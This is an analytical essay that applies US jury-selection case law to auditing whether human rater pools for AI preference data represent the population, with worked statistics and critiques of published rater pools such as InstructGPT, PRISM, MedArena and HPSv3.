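A case from Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, shows that neglect can be hard to distinguish from exclusion. From 2002 the county's software marked everyone who had been sent a questionnaire as "active", which prevented the county from contacting them again. Staff had stopped pursuing people who didn't reply, because they thought it wasn't worth the effort. Anyone who ignored one letter was therefore permanently off the list, and replies were rarest in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Hannaford-Agor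 counts the software's suppression of these names as systematic exclusion. But when a defendant challenged the county's juries, the court refused to count the roughly 5 points of the 13.9-percentage-point gap that were due to unanswered letters, because it attributed them to poverty.

Hannaford-Agor's theory is more reasonable because it limits when a court is liable. A challenger would still have to show where in the process the group was lost and how the court's neglect caused the loss, and a court that had taken every sensible step would not be liable for any remaining shortfall. California's highest court had already moved in this direction in 1978, when it ruled that courts could no longer rely on voter lists alone once computers could merge several lists, according to the Center for Jury Studies' *The fair cross section requirement in the wake of Berghuis v. Smith*.

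Her argument is stronger for AI developers than for courts in one respect, because a legislature often dictates a court's source lists and its jurors' pay, whereas a developer or its vendor chooses the platform, the pay, the hours and the devices that raters may use. If a rating tool works only on a desktop computer, people who own only a phone can't take part, and the developer could change that. The argument is weaker in another respect, because a court can order people to appear and a developer can only invite them. An auditor could reasonably treat a cause as systematic if the developer had an affordable remedy and didn't try it. Refusal to work on AI at any rate of pay would then count as an outside cause, but failure to invite people would not.

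### The stages raters pass through

The first selection stage is geography. A vendor can only recruit where it operates, and it may leave a country without notice. The news site Rest of World reported in March 2024 that Remotasks, a platform run by the data vendor Scale AI, had cut off workers in Kenya and other countries. For its early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic invited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk only if they were based in the United States and held the platform's "Master" qualification, which excluded everyone else before anyone had looked at their judgment.

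Tests come next. The best-known example is InstructGPT. As OpenAI's 2022 paper on the model explains, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
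- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI used rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the writing. It added the last question because it wanted a varied team but could not, for legal reasons, hire by demographic group.

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes a longer screening process. Candidates took a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and had to score 90% on its first section to continue. In a later test, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed only if they agreed with the earlier judgments of Meta's own team on more than 26. An auditor can use these rules to decide what to ask for, but they predate today's models and may not match what vendors do in 2026.

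A language test and a test of agreement with the researchers can both reduce a group's share of the rating pool, but the agreement test also selects raters by their preferences, which the ratings are meant to measure. Someone who reads every answer carefully and prefers shorter ones will fail if the researchers prefer longer ones. Whether a developer can justify such a test is a separate question from whether the test caused the shortfall.

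OpenAI's paper includes a rare comparison between raters who passed its screening test and raters hired from the same vendors without taking it. The unscreened raters liked the finished model as much as the screened ones did. They also agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, so the test doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. But OpenAI made this comparison to check the model, and it provides little evidence about whether the test changed the team's makeup.

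Selection continues after hiring. Vendors remove raters for poor work, as the DICES researchers did with 19 of their 123 raters. Others drop out. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, 1,500 people completed the opening survey and 1,396 went on to the conversations. Developers may also discard individual ratings. For its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, Nvidia collected several ratings of each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed most closely. A rater who often disagrees with the others would still count as a member of such a project's pool but would have less influence on the data.

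Finally, a few raters may supply most of the data. When Anthropic reviewed its early Mechanical Turk data after several weeks, it found that about 20 people had supplied 80% of it. The researchers then read samples of those people's conversations and chose which people to keep. An auditor who checked only whom Anthropic had invited would have missed both the concentration and the second round of selection.

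### Following a group from stage to stage

Courts have occasionally traced a group's share through jury selection step by step. In *United States v. Green* (2005), in the District of Massachusetts, Judge Nancy Gertner found that Black people were 20% of the population in Suffolk County, which contains Boston, 7% in the larger area from which the federal court drew its jurors, and 3% of the available jury wheel. The drop from 20% to 7% came from the choice to prosecute in federal court. That drop counts toward the shortfall only if the benchmark is Suffolk County, so an auditor has to choose the benchmark community before tracing the shortfall.

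For raters, the method has five steps:

1. List every point at which people or ratings enter or leave, including the vendor's own steps.
2. Ask people about their group membership when they apply, and keep the answers away from whoever scores the tests. If the vendor asks only those it hires, nobody can later find out who failed.
3. Calculate the group's share after each stage. At the last stage, use the rating-weighted share.
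4. Divide each share by the one before it, and subtract the result from 1. This is the relative loss.
5. Investigate the stage with the largest relative loss first.

Step 4 divides a group's share after a stage, t, by its share before the stage, s. The ratio t/s equals the group's chance of getting through divided by the average person's chance. A ratio of 0.5 means members of the group got through half as often as people overall.

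Suppose a group makes up 20% of a country's adults, and the auditor finds the following:

| After this stage | Group's share | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: the country's adults | 20% | | |
| Registered with the vendor | 18% | 2 | 10% |
| Applied to the project | 12% | 6 | 33% |
| Passed the screening task | 7% | 5 | 42% |
| Ratings in the final dataset | 5% | 2 | 29% |

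The screening task is the first stage to investigate because it removed a larger fraction of the group's remaining share than the application did. Members of the group passed it only 58% as often as the average applicant (7/12). The largest drop in percentage points, six, came at the application stage, but the group's share was higher before that stage.

The ratios multiply to give the whole shortfall: 0.90 × 0.67 × 0.58 × 0.71 = 0.25, which is 5% divided by 20%. The auditor can therefore estimate what each repair would achieve. If the screening task had been neutral and the other stages had stayed the same, the group would have ended with about 9% of the ratings. A neutral application stage would have given it about 8%. No single repair would bring the group to even half of its 20% benchmark.

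If only 25 people took the screening task, and three of them were from the group, one person's poor performance could change the ranking of the stages. The auditor should therefore repeat the count over several batches, as Duren did with his weekly venires. If the screening task comes out worst in nine batches out of ten, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Telling a failed test from a decision to leave

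The 42% loss in the example looks like the work of a biased test. It might not be, because people can drop out of a test as well as fail it. Suppose 2,000 people started the screening task, and the vendor recorded what happened to each of them:

| | Group members | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 240 | 1,760 | 12% |
| Finished it | 150 | 1,600 | 8.6% |
| Passed it | 42 | 558 | 7% |

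About 63% of the group finished the task, compared with 91% of the others. Among those who finished, 28% of the group passed, compared with 35% of the others. Under the standard deviation test, as Re uses it, the gap in pass rates is about 1.7 standard deviations, which chance could produce. The gap in completion rates is far too large to be due to chance. Lowering the pass mark would therefore do little for this group, since most of the loss happened before anyone marked the test.

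The selection process may be responsible for applicants quitting, even if the developer says they selected themselves out. An unpaid, hour-long test will put off people who can't spare the time, and a test that doesn't work with a screen reader will stop blind applicants halfway. The developer can check for causes like these by changing one condition for a random half of applicants. If paying people to take the test brings the group's completion rate close to everyone else's, the decision not to pay them caused most of the gap.

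The clearest way to measure the whole effect of a screening test is to waive it for a randomly chosen half of the applicants. That half goes straight to the work, with their ratings kept out of the training data until the audit is over. Because the choice is random, the two halves should start with about the same mix of people. If the group makes up 12% of those who begin work without the test and 7% of those who had to pass it, the test caused the difference, through failures and dropouts combined.

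People who never apply are harder to study because they leave no test scores. In the example, the group fell from 18% of the vendor's workers to 12% of applicants. An auditor would first check whether the vendor invited everyone at the same rate, and whether it had stopped contacting people who ignored an earlier invitation, as Wayne County did. If the invitations were even, the vendor could send a random sample of workers a second invitation with higher pay or more flexible hours. If the group responds to the better terms, its members had been declining the original terms, which the developer set. If they still stay away after several such offers, self-selection becomes the more likely explanation.

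## Quality screens and expert raters

A screening test can reduce a group's share of the rater pool and still be worth keeping, because some applicants may be unable to do the work. In a jury case, this kind of defence comes after the prima facie case, when the state has to justify the rule that kept people out.

### What the selector has to show

In *Duren*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule responsible for the exclusion must have a significant state interest that it "manifestly and primarily advanced", and that a merely rational reason isn't enough. Missouri's lawyer could name only one such interest, protecting women's role in home and family life. The Court accepted that some women had duties at home that kept them from serving, but Missouri had excused every woman because of those duties. Convenience didn't justify treating women as a single class either, because courts already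 decided individually which men to excuse. The Court thought an exemption tailored to people who look after children would have survived.

The federal court whose district included Jackson County already had something close to this. It excused people in certain occupations, as Missouri did, and women caring for children, but not women in general. Women made up 39.8% of its jurors, compared with 14.5% of the people on Jackson County's venires.

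An auditor can turn these demands into three questions about any rater screen:

1. What error in the ratings does it prevent?
2. By how much does it reduce that error?
3. Would a narrower screen do as well?

Suppose a vendor gives applicants an hour-long writing test, which it says keeps out people who misread the answers. The auditor waives the test for a random sample of applicants and mixes in some comparisons with an obvious winner, such as a complete answer against one that breaks off halfway. The same people then take the writing test and a five-minute reading check, so the auditor can work out whom each screen would have admitted:

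| Screen | Wrong choices on the obvious pairs | Group's share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 12% |
| Five-minute reading check | 4% | 11% |
| Hour-long writing test | 3.5% | 7% |

The reading check prevents nearly as many errors as the writing test, and it reduces the group's share by one point instead of five. The vendor would have to explain why another half a percentage point of accuracy justifies reducing the group's share by four more points.

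Justice Rehnquist warned in his dissent that the ruling would force courts to give up broad exemptions and excuse people case by case. Doctors and nurses whom a small town could hardly spare would wait in jury rooms for a judge to release them. Individual screening is a real burden for a court that summons thousands of people, but a much smaller one for a vendor, whose applicants already take tests that software can mark.

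### Removing inconsistent raters

The same questions apply when vendors remove raters whose work looks unreliable. Unreliable ratings are a legitimate concern. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a preference at all. In the PRISM data, they found someone who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

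To see how such people affect the totals, they used a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had collected. In it, 100 people each scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

**Inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores**

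where each random set has as many requests as the theme. A ratio near 0 means the person scored everything on that theme alike. A ratio of 1 means their scores varied as much within the theme as they would in a random handful of requests.

Both headline figures overstate the effect of removing the inconsistent raters, which reportedly flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifted the mean rating by over 13 points on the 100-point scale.

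The more consistent half of the pool gave scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half's. Dropping either half would move the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's verdict. On 17 requests, panels drawn only from the consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all the raters. Panels drawn only from the inconsistent half differed on 11. Together these are 28 of 150, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to count both sets of flips. Removing the inconsistent raters would then have flipped 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

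Ordinary requests would probably produce fewer flips than this, because Li and colleagues chose requests that would divide people. They aimed for 84% of them to fall between 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (unambiguously harmful).

Even with these corrections, a filter that changes one verdict in nine needs a justification. Less consistent raters tended to be more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a warning that unstable judgments are making the totals more permissive. But filtering out these raters may also remove a genuinely more permissive point of view.

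The ratio counts varied scores within a theme as inconsistency, even though the requests in a theme can differ widely. Suppose five privacy requests range from how to lock down your own account to how to find a stranger's home address. One rater finds anything about privacy alarming and scores the requests 75, 80, 80, 80 and 85. Another scores them 5, 10, 40, 80 and 95. If random sets of five scores from each rater have a variance of 1,000, the first rater's ratio is 0.01 and the second's is 1.3. The filter would keep the first rater and drop the second, who may well have read the requests more carefully.

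This problem is likely to arise in the PluriHarms data. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selected requests that covered a range of harm levels and topics.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, sex, age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. They conclude that developers can't use demographics to screen for inconsistency. A developer could therefore screen out half of a pool like this one, keep roughly the same demographic mix, and still lose many of its more permissive members. Checking the demographics of the people removed would not reveal that loss.

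### Telling noise from a viewpoint

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the two. Suppose a fraction e of the raters choose between two answers at random, and a share a of the others prefer the first answer. The first answer's overall share is

(1 − e) × a + e × 0.5,

which is above one half whenever a is above one half. If 20% of raters choose at random and 60% of the rest prefer the first answer, it gets 58% overall. Removing the random choosers raises this to 60%. They had shrunk the majority but could not have reversed it.

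So if a filter reverses many majorities in a large pool, it has removed people who leaned one way. That lean could still come from carelessness, as when someone always clicks the left-hand answer, so a developer should shuffle the order of the answers. In small panels, chance alone can also reverse a majority, which may account for some of the 17 flips. The auditor can check this by repeatedly removing the same number of raters at random and counting how many verdicts change.

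Average scores are harder to interpret because a person who clicks at random on a 0–100 scale averages about 50, and so looks permissive whenever the careful raters average more than that. Researchers can tell random clickers from permissive raters by including plainly harmless requests. A permissive rater scores a question about the weather near 0, while a random clicker still averages about 50.

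The auditor can also split the removed raters into two random halves and compare which answer each half prefers on every pair. If the raters were guessing, the halves would agree on about half of the pairs. If the halves agree on 80%, the raters were responding to what they read.

Judgments on repeated items are better grounds for removing a rater than the inconsistency ratio, because a person with a settled view should judge the same answers much the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 repeats per person. At 50 cents a rating, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the cost of a batch of 10,000 ratings.

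A rater can fail a repeat test and still have a view. One PRISM rater gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Averaging the two scores is a narrower remedy than removing the rater, because it keeps whatever view the rater has.

If raters answered survey questions about their values before they started, the developer can compare the answers of raters a filter would remove with those of raters it would keep. The developer also has to measure the filter's benefit. It can't rely on the study by Ghafouri and colleagues for this, because they leave open whether filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

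### Testing individuals and excluding classes

Two cases from the 1940s deal with fitness to serve. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Thiel v. Southern Pacific Co.* (1946), a passenger who had jumped out of the window of a moving train sued the railroad for failing to guard him. He lost before a federal jury in San Francisco, where the court clerk had left everyone who worked for a daily wage off the jury lists. The clerk skipped any man listed in the city directory as a longshoreman, for example, because jurors earned $4 a day and judges always excused men who would lose $10 by serving.

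The Court threw out the verdict, even though at least five of the twelve jurors came from the working class. It held that competence "is an individual rather than a group or class matter". A judge could excuse a worker for whom jury service would be a real hardship, but the clerk could not assume that it would be one for every worker. The Court relied on its authority to supervise federal courts and did not decide the constitutional question. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought the clerk's practice was meant to spare the people who could least afford to serve.

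A vendor acts like the clerk when it closes a project to a whole country because many earlier applicants there failed the English test. It may even mean well, wanting to spare people an unpaid test they would probably fail. But some would pass, and the vendor could let them take it.

New York did test people individually. In *Fay v. New York* (1947), a "blue ribbon" jury, the kind used for important or complicated cases, had convicted two union officials of extortion. Jury officials had questioned people individually under oath to narrow a general panel of about 60,000 to a special panel of about 3,000. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system. It found the standards closely related to a juror's suitability, and said that states could test intelligence and understanding of English even if the tests disqualified more manual workers than others.

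*Fay* gives only limited support to a strict screen. Its defendants had to prove deliberate discrimination, and the Sixth Amendment did not yet bind the states, so New York never had to meet the standard that Missouri failed in *Duren*. The Court also split 5–4. Mahoney, in *Blue Ribbon Jury*, is unsure whether blue ribbon juries would satisfy the modern rule, and notes that they have fallen out of use.

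New York's screen removed people who could not follow English, but also people whose views on circumstantial evidence or the death penalty would stop them from convicting. Removing people for their opinions, as in *Lockhart*, is a poor model for screening raters, because their opinions are often what the developer wants to record. Rejecting raters for disagreeing with the researchers about matters of taste makes sense only if, in Coyne's terms, the raters are there to extend the designers' judgment.

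In *Moore v. New York* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the special juries again. Justice Frank Murphy, who had written the *Thiel* opinion, dissented. He thought the state had picked people for a trait that made them more useful for winning convictions, and his objection did not depend on showing that any economic, racial or social group was missing. An auditor could raise the same objection to a consistency filter that made the pool stricter but left every demographic group's share unchanged.

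The idea of a blue ribbon panel has returned for AI. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) propose screening raters with tests, such as one of rationality. In their experiment, people who did well on the test gave the same verdict 92% of the time when they judged the same answers twice, compared with 45% for those who did badly. But there were only ten participants, and they were marking answers to rationality questions, which have correct solutions. One PhD student had written the answer key. People who are good at such questions may well be better at marking them, but the experiment didn't test whether they are better judges of a chatbot's tone.

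### Are the experts competent for the task?

A quality screen is most justified when the task needs expert knowledge. Even then, an auditor should check separately whether the raters are competent for the particular task and whether they are a cross-section of their profession, because a pool can pass one check and fail the other.

The 11 clinicians who checked the test cases in *PhysicianBench* (2026) are far from a cross-section. The researchers recruited all of them through networks at Stanford, and eight worked in internal medicine without a further specialty such as cardiology. But specialists had already written the clinical answers, so the reviewers only had to confirm that each case matched the original answer, made clinical sense and was safe. A good general doctor can probably do that. The same 11 people would be poorly suited to judge which of two cancer treatment plans is better.

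Credential requirements seldom come with evidence that they prevent errors. *ProMedical* (2026) describes medical preference data judged by ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice. The stated reason for the minimum is that experienced doctors can handle ambiguous cases. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many errors the rule prevents, or whether a doctor in her fourth year of practice who passed a short test on the same material would make more. When two physicians disagreed about which answer was better, a third, senior physician decided. This works well if one answer is wrong, but if both treatments are legitimate, it records a split in the profession as a single "correct" label.

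Much of an expert's preference may have little to do with expertise. On the website MedArena, clinicians enter a medical question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The choices are used to rank models, but the task is the same as in a preference rating. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 choices, 153 of which came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity.

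A medical licence is good evidence that a rater can spot a wrong dose, but much weaker evidence that they know which explanation a frightened patient will understand. Patients are probably better judges of that. A developer could have doctors rate accuracy and patients rate clarity, which would limit the licence requirement to the ratings where it prevents errors.

MedArena's clinicians also write their own questions. People often ask about things they don't know, so a family doctor who asks about a rare disease may struggle to tell which answer is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong but persuasive answers could win.

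### Are they a cross-section of their profession?

Professional registers can supply the benchmark this question needs. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) publishes counts based on the American Medical Association's physician file. The AAMC's *2022 Physician Specialty Data Report* (2023) lists 120,342 active physicians in internal medicine in 2021, 118,641 in family medicine or general practice, and 60,305 in pediatrics. Becker's Physician Leadership's *6 stats on the physician workforce* gives the report's total as about 950,000. These three specialties were still the largest in 2025, according to the AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026).

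By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted at least one preference to MedArena. Here is how they compare with the register:

| Group | US physicians | MedArena clinicians | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 12.7% | 13% | None | None |
| Family medicine and general practice | 12.5% | 12% | 0.5 points | 4% |
| Pediatrics | 6.3% | About 5% at most | About 1.3 points or more | About 21% or more |
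| Late career (55 or older; over 20 years licensed) | 46.7% | 19% | About 28 points | About 59% |
| Women | 37.1% | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

In the second row, MedArena lists family medicine (7%) and general practice (5%) separately, while the AAMC counts them together. An auditor who compared MedArena's 7% with the AAMC's 12.5% would report a spurious comparative disparity of 44%.

The figure for pediatrics is an inference. Wu and colleagues name only the three most common specialties, and the third has 5%, so pediatrics has at most about 5% and could have far less. But MedArena's clinicians are spread over 106 specialties, more than twice as many as the AAMC report covers, so some children's doctors may be listed under narrower specialties.

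The clearest shortfall is in experience. Only 19% of MedArena's clinicians have held a licence for more than 20 years, while almost half of US physicians are at least 55. Age and years licensed are different measures, but a doctor who qualified at 30 has 25 years of experience by 55, and many doctors in their early fifties have more than 20. The real gap is therefore probably at least as large as the table suggests. It is well past the limits of 10 points and 25% that an audit might use to flag a group. To find out whether the gap matters, an auditor would have newer and longer-serving doctors judge the same pairs, including some on which the official advice has changed since the older doctors trained.

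These comparisons are also approximate because up to 16% of the clinicians who gave their credentials were physician assistants, nurse practitioners or members of other professions, whom the AAMC's counts leave out. An auditor with the original records would compare each profession with its own register.

The table also counts people rather than ratings. MedArena's clinicians gave an average of 4.4 preferences each, but most gave only a few and a small number gave many. If ten neurologists had given 40 each, they would have supplied a quarter of the data, and neurology would be heavily overrepresented in the ratings even though the headcount looked balanced.

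For factual questions, matching raters to questions matters more than matching the pool to the profession. *LiveClin* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, set its human baseline by giving each case to a physician in the relevant specialty. It also published how many of its 78 physicians worked in each field. There were 20 in general internal medicine or geriatrics but only one kidney specialist, so the baseline for kidney cases may rest on a single person.

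Country is harder to check. MedArena verifies US clinicians through their national provider number or through Doximity, a professional network that over 80% of US doctors have joined. Clinicians elsewhere enter credentials that nobody verifies, and Wu and colleagues publish no breakdown by country. Country matters because medical practice varies. Some of MedArena's questions concern US billing and insurance appeals, which a doctor in Kenya would know little about. A developer that sells a medical chatbot in Kenya needs doctors who know which drugs Kenyan clinics stock.

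*CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-ray readings, documents its experts' locations much better. It names the 71 countries of its 501 radiologists and trainees and charts the contributions of the 25 countries that supplied the most. But the average is only seven people per country, and covering many countries doesn't show that each has the right share. An auditor would compare each country's share of the readings with its share of the world's radiologists, or use separate national benchmarks if practice differs between countries.

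No register records which school of thought an expert belongs to. Two competent specialists may disagree about whether to treat a slow-growing cancer now or watch it, and a pool recruited from one hospital may include specialists from only one side. If someone has surveyed the profession on the question, the auditor can compare the experts' answers with the survey's. Otherwise the auditor can only check that each major school has several members in the pool, not whether its share is right.

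### Where the test stops working for expertise

The second part of the test compares a group's share of the pool with its share of the population, which doesn't help when raters need to be competent. About 950,000 of roughly 267 million US adults are physicians, so a perfectly representative pool of 1,000 adults would contain three or four. For a question about drug doses, the developer would want all 1,000 to be competent. The useful measurement is how often raters are wrong on questions with known answers.

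The first part fails too. People who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one may belong to many distinctive groups, but their inability isn't a perspective the pool needs. The third part still works, since an auditor can trace which step let incompetent raters in or kept competent ones out. The demand for a justification also still works, and it is the main check on a screen presented as a measure of competence.

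Among competent raters, all three parts of the test apply again, with the register in place of the census. But a register can have the same fault as Missouri's voter list. Women are 37.1% of active US physicians and about half of adults, so a pool that matched the register would reproduce the profession's imbalance. That is acceptable when the question is what most doctors would advise. It is harder to defend when the question is how bluntly a chatbot should describe a poor prognosis, because the answer depends partly on values, and a medical degree doesn't entitle anyone to a larger say in those. For such ratings, the benchmark should be the adult public, including patients.

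An auditor should establish which raters are competent before comparing them with the register. Otherwise, a pool could reach the right share of pediatricians by counting some who can't do the task.

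## Published rater pools under the test

An auditor can try the whole test on four rater pools whose makers have described their raters. Each example covers the benchmark, group, disparities, cause, justification and verdict, in that order. A shortfall counts if it reaches 10 percentage points or a comparative disparity of 25%. In most of these pools, older people are the group to check first, because age affected HUMAINE's chatbot rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. Where a pool's makers give no population figures, the benchmarks are rounded from census data and population estimates.

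### InstructGPT's labelers

InstructGPT is an old model, but OpenAI published more about its raters than developers usually do. OpenAI did not name a benchmark population to compare them with. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), its researchers had earlier written that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. At least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, so US adults are a reasonable benchmark, if a narrow one. About 38% of US adults are 55 or older.

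*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 19 raters answered OpenAI's voluntary, anonymous survey. The whole team numbered 40, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Only one of the 19 respondents (5%) was 55 or older. Taken at face value, that is an absolute disparity of 33 percentage points and a comparative disparity of 86%.

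But 21 people didn't answer. If none of them was 55 or older, the group's share of the pool was 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If all of them were, it was 22 in 40, or 55%, and older people were overrepresented. The pool would stay below both limits if at least 11 of the 21 were 55 or older. That seems unlikely because only one of the 19 respondents was in that age group, but the survey can't rule it out.

The survey also had no South Asian option. Ten people identified as Southeast Asian, although only four gave their nationality as Filipino. Another four were Bangladeshi, and some of them probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option. An auditor looking for South Asian raters in these results would wrongly conclude that there were none.

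OpenAI's screening test may have affected the mix of raters, but the company published no counts of who applied or who failed, so nobody can trace the cause. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can link its answers to the ratings either. The legal limits OpenAI cited on whom it could hire explain why it set no quotas, but not why the counts are missing, since a company can record who applies without choosing among them by age. A shortfall of older raters is likely but unproven. If the raters' job was only to extend the designers' judgment, they didn't need to be a cross-section.

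### PRISM as a whole

PRISM has 1,500 participants living in 38 countries, so the only benchmark that covers all of them is the world's adult population. About one in six adults worldwide lives in India. No PRISM participant lived there, although nine were born there. For people living in India, the absolute disparity is therefore about 17 points and the comparative disparity is 100%.

No one has tested whether they are a distinctive group. PRISM can't be used to test this because only one person rated the answers to each prompt, so there is no agreement between raters to measure.

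The cause is easier to find because Kirk and colleagues published the number of workers available to them in each place. They recruited through Prolific, where only 196 of the 111,572 workers who spoke fluent English lived in Asia. India alone has more than 100 million English speakers, so the shortage comes from the makeup of Prolific's workforce rather than the language requirement.

The researchers also required people to live in the country where they were born. This reduced the number of eligible workers in Asia by 84%, from 196 to 32, but reduced the number in the United States by only 5%. The researchers included 18 of the 32 eligible workers in Asia and 386 of the 36,205 in the United States, so an eligible worker in Asia was more than 50 times as likely to take part as one in the United States.

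The birthplace rule has a good justification, because it was meant to keep out expatriates, and an American living in Tokyo is a poor substitute for a Japanese rater. Relying on a single vendor is harder to justify because it serves only convenience, which the U.S. Supreme Court did not accept as a justification from Missouri. However, recruitment cost about £15,000 in total, so a second vendor might have been a serious expense. If people in India judge chatbots differently, there is a prima facie case against anyone who claims that the full pool represents the world's opinion. Kirk and colleagues avoid that claim and write that the pool skews White, Western and educated.

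PRISM also shows that headcount and rating-weighted shares can agree. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) converted PRISM's scores into 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters. The 230 people in PRISM's census-matched US sample made up 16.5% of those raters and supplied 16.5% of the pairs (9,541). Most participants had about six conversations each, so nobody could dominate the data.

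### PRISM's census-matched samples

Kirk and colleagues tried to match their UK and US samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US, then dropped some to improve the match, leaving 243 and 230. Every group in the trimmed samples is within about 7 percentage points of its benchmark share.

The clearest remaining shortfall in the UK sample is people aged 65 and over, who make up about 23.5% of adults in England and Wales, the area the benchmark covers. The researchers chart the gaps without giving numbers, so readers can't tell from the chart alone whether this one exceeds the 25% limit on comparative disparity. A gap of 5 points would be a disparity of 21%, and a gap of 7 points would be 30%. An auditor could calculate the exact figure from the participants' survey answers, which are public.

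The shortfall of older people is borderline under the test, and one of Prolific's rules is partly the cause. If a place reserved for someone over 65 stays empty for too long, Prolific gives it to someone from another group. The rule is inherent in the process and will tend to repeat the shortfall, although nobody designed it to exclude older people. Its justification is speed. The researchers collected all their data in one month and paid £9 an hour, so a narrower remedy would have been to keep the places open longer or pay older people more.

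The US sample has too many White participants and too few in a category called "Other", which is mostly Hispanic. The benchmark used for comparison adds up to 298 million adults, about 31 million more than the country has. The researchers combined separate census tables for each ethnic group, so they may have counted some Hispanic people twice, once as Hispanic and once under a race. If so, the Hispanic share of adults in the benchmark is too low, and the true shortfall is larger than the chart shows.

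### HPSv3

To train HPSv3, a model that scores computer-generated images, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had people choose the better of two images made from the same description. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. The researchers describe these raters as a "well-balanced and diverse group" and report that 88.95% were between 18 and 40.

They don't state which population the raters should resemble, or where the raters live. This hardly matters for age, because at most 11.05% of the raters were over 40. The absolute disparity therefore reaches 10 points for any population in which at least 21% of adults are over 40, which includes every large country. Against US adults, about 60% of whom are over 40, the absolute disparity is 49 points and the comparative disparity is 82%.

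The gender split, 56% women and 44% men, better supports calling the group balanced. The researchers also argue that a young team is familiar with current fashion, and that its choices reflect the tastes of "fashion-conscious consumers". That would be a sound reason to recruit young people for a model of young people's taste, but this model is supposed to measure human preference in general.

The source of the age figures is unclear. In a passage on limitations, Ma and colleagues write that information about raters' age and ethnicity "was not collected or utilized during data annotation". A vendor may have collected the ages separately, in which case an auditor would need the vendor's records to check the figures.

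Nobody has shown that people over 40 are a distinctive group for this task. HUMAINE compared chatbots, and older people might disagree with younger ones about chatbots while agreeing about pictures. The 9 to 19 judgments on each pair would be enough to test this if someone linked them to the raters' ages.

The entry test is a possible cause. Applicants had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The artists agreed with one another about 80% of the time. An applicant who matches their answers at that rate has only a 63% chance of passing, and one who matches them 70% of the time has a 24% chance. A modest difference in taste between age groups could therefore produce a large difference in pass rates. But the researchers published no count of applicants by age, so the test's effect is unknown.

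Screening raters by their agreement with artists is also weakly justified when the goal is to measure ordinary preferences. A narrower screen could use pairs with an obvious winner, such as one picture that matches the description and one that doesn't. Under the fair cross-section test, the shortfall is proven, but there is no evidence about its cause.

Even a full set of records on this team would cover less than half of the training data, because only about 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs came from the new comparisons. The rest came from older datasets and from the choices of Midjourney users, and Ma and colleagues give no ages for any of those people.

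### Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta told the raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so their ratings are evidence about what people want. The cross-section test applies directly to such ratings.

Meta's benchmark was each country's users of generative AI. Meta gave its vendor target figures for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) contains only the results. An auditor can still estimate the French target for people aged 55 and over. Meta selected a balanced subset of raters in each country and reported how closely it matched the targets. That age group made up 17.3% of the French subset, 5 to 10 points below the target because Meta had too few older raters, so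 the target was between about 22% and 27%.

Raters aged 55 or older made up 7.7% of the full French sample. The absolute disparity is 15 to 20 points and the comparative disparity is 65% to 72%. Another 12% of the French raters have no age on record, but even if they were all 55 or older, the group would fall short of the lowest possible target. The gap is about eight standard deviations, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

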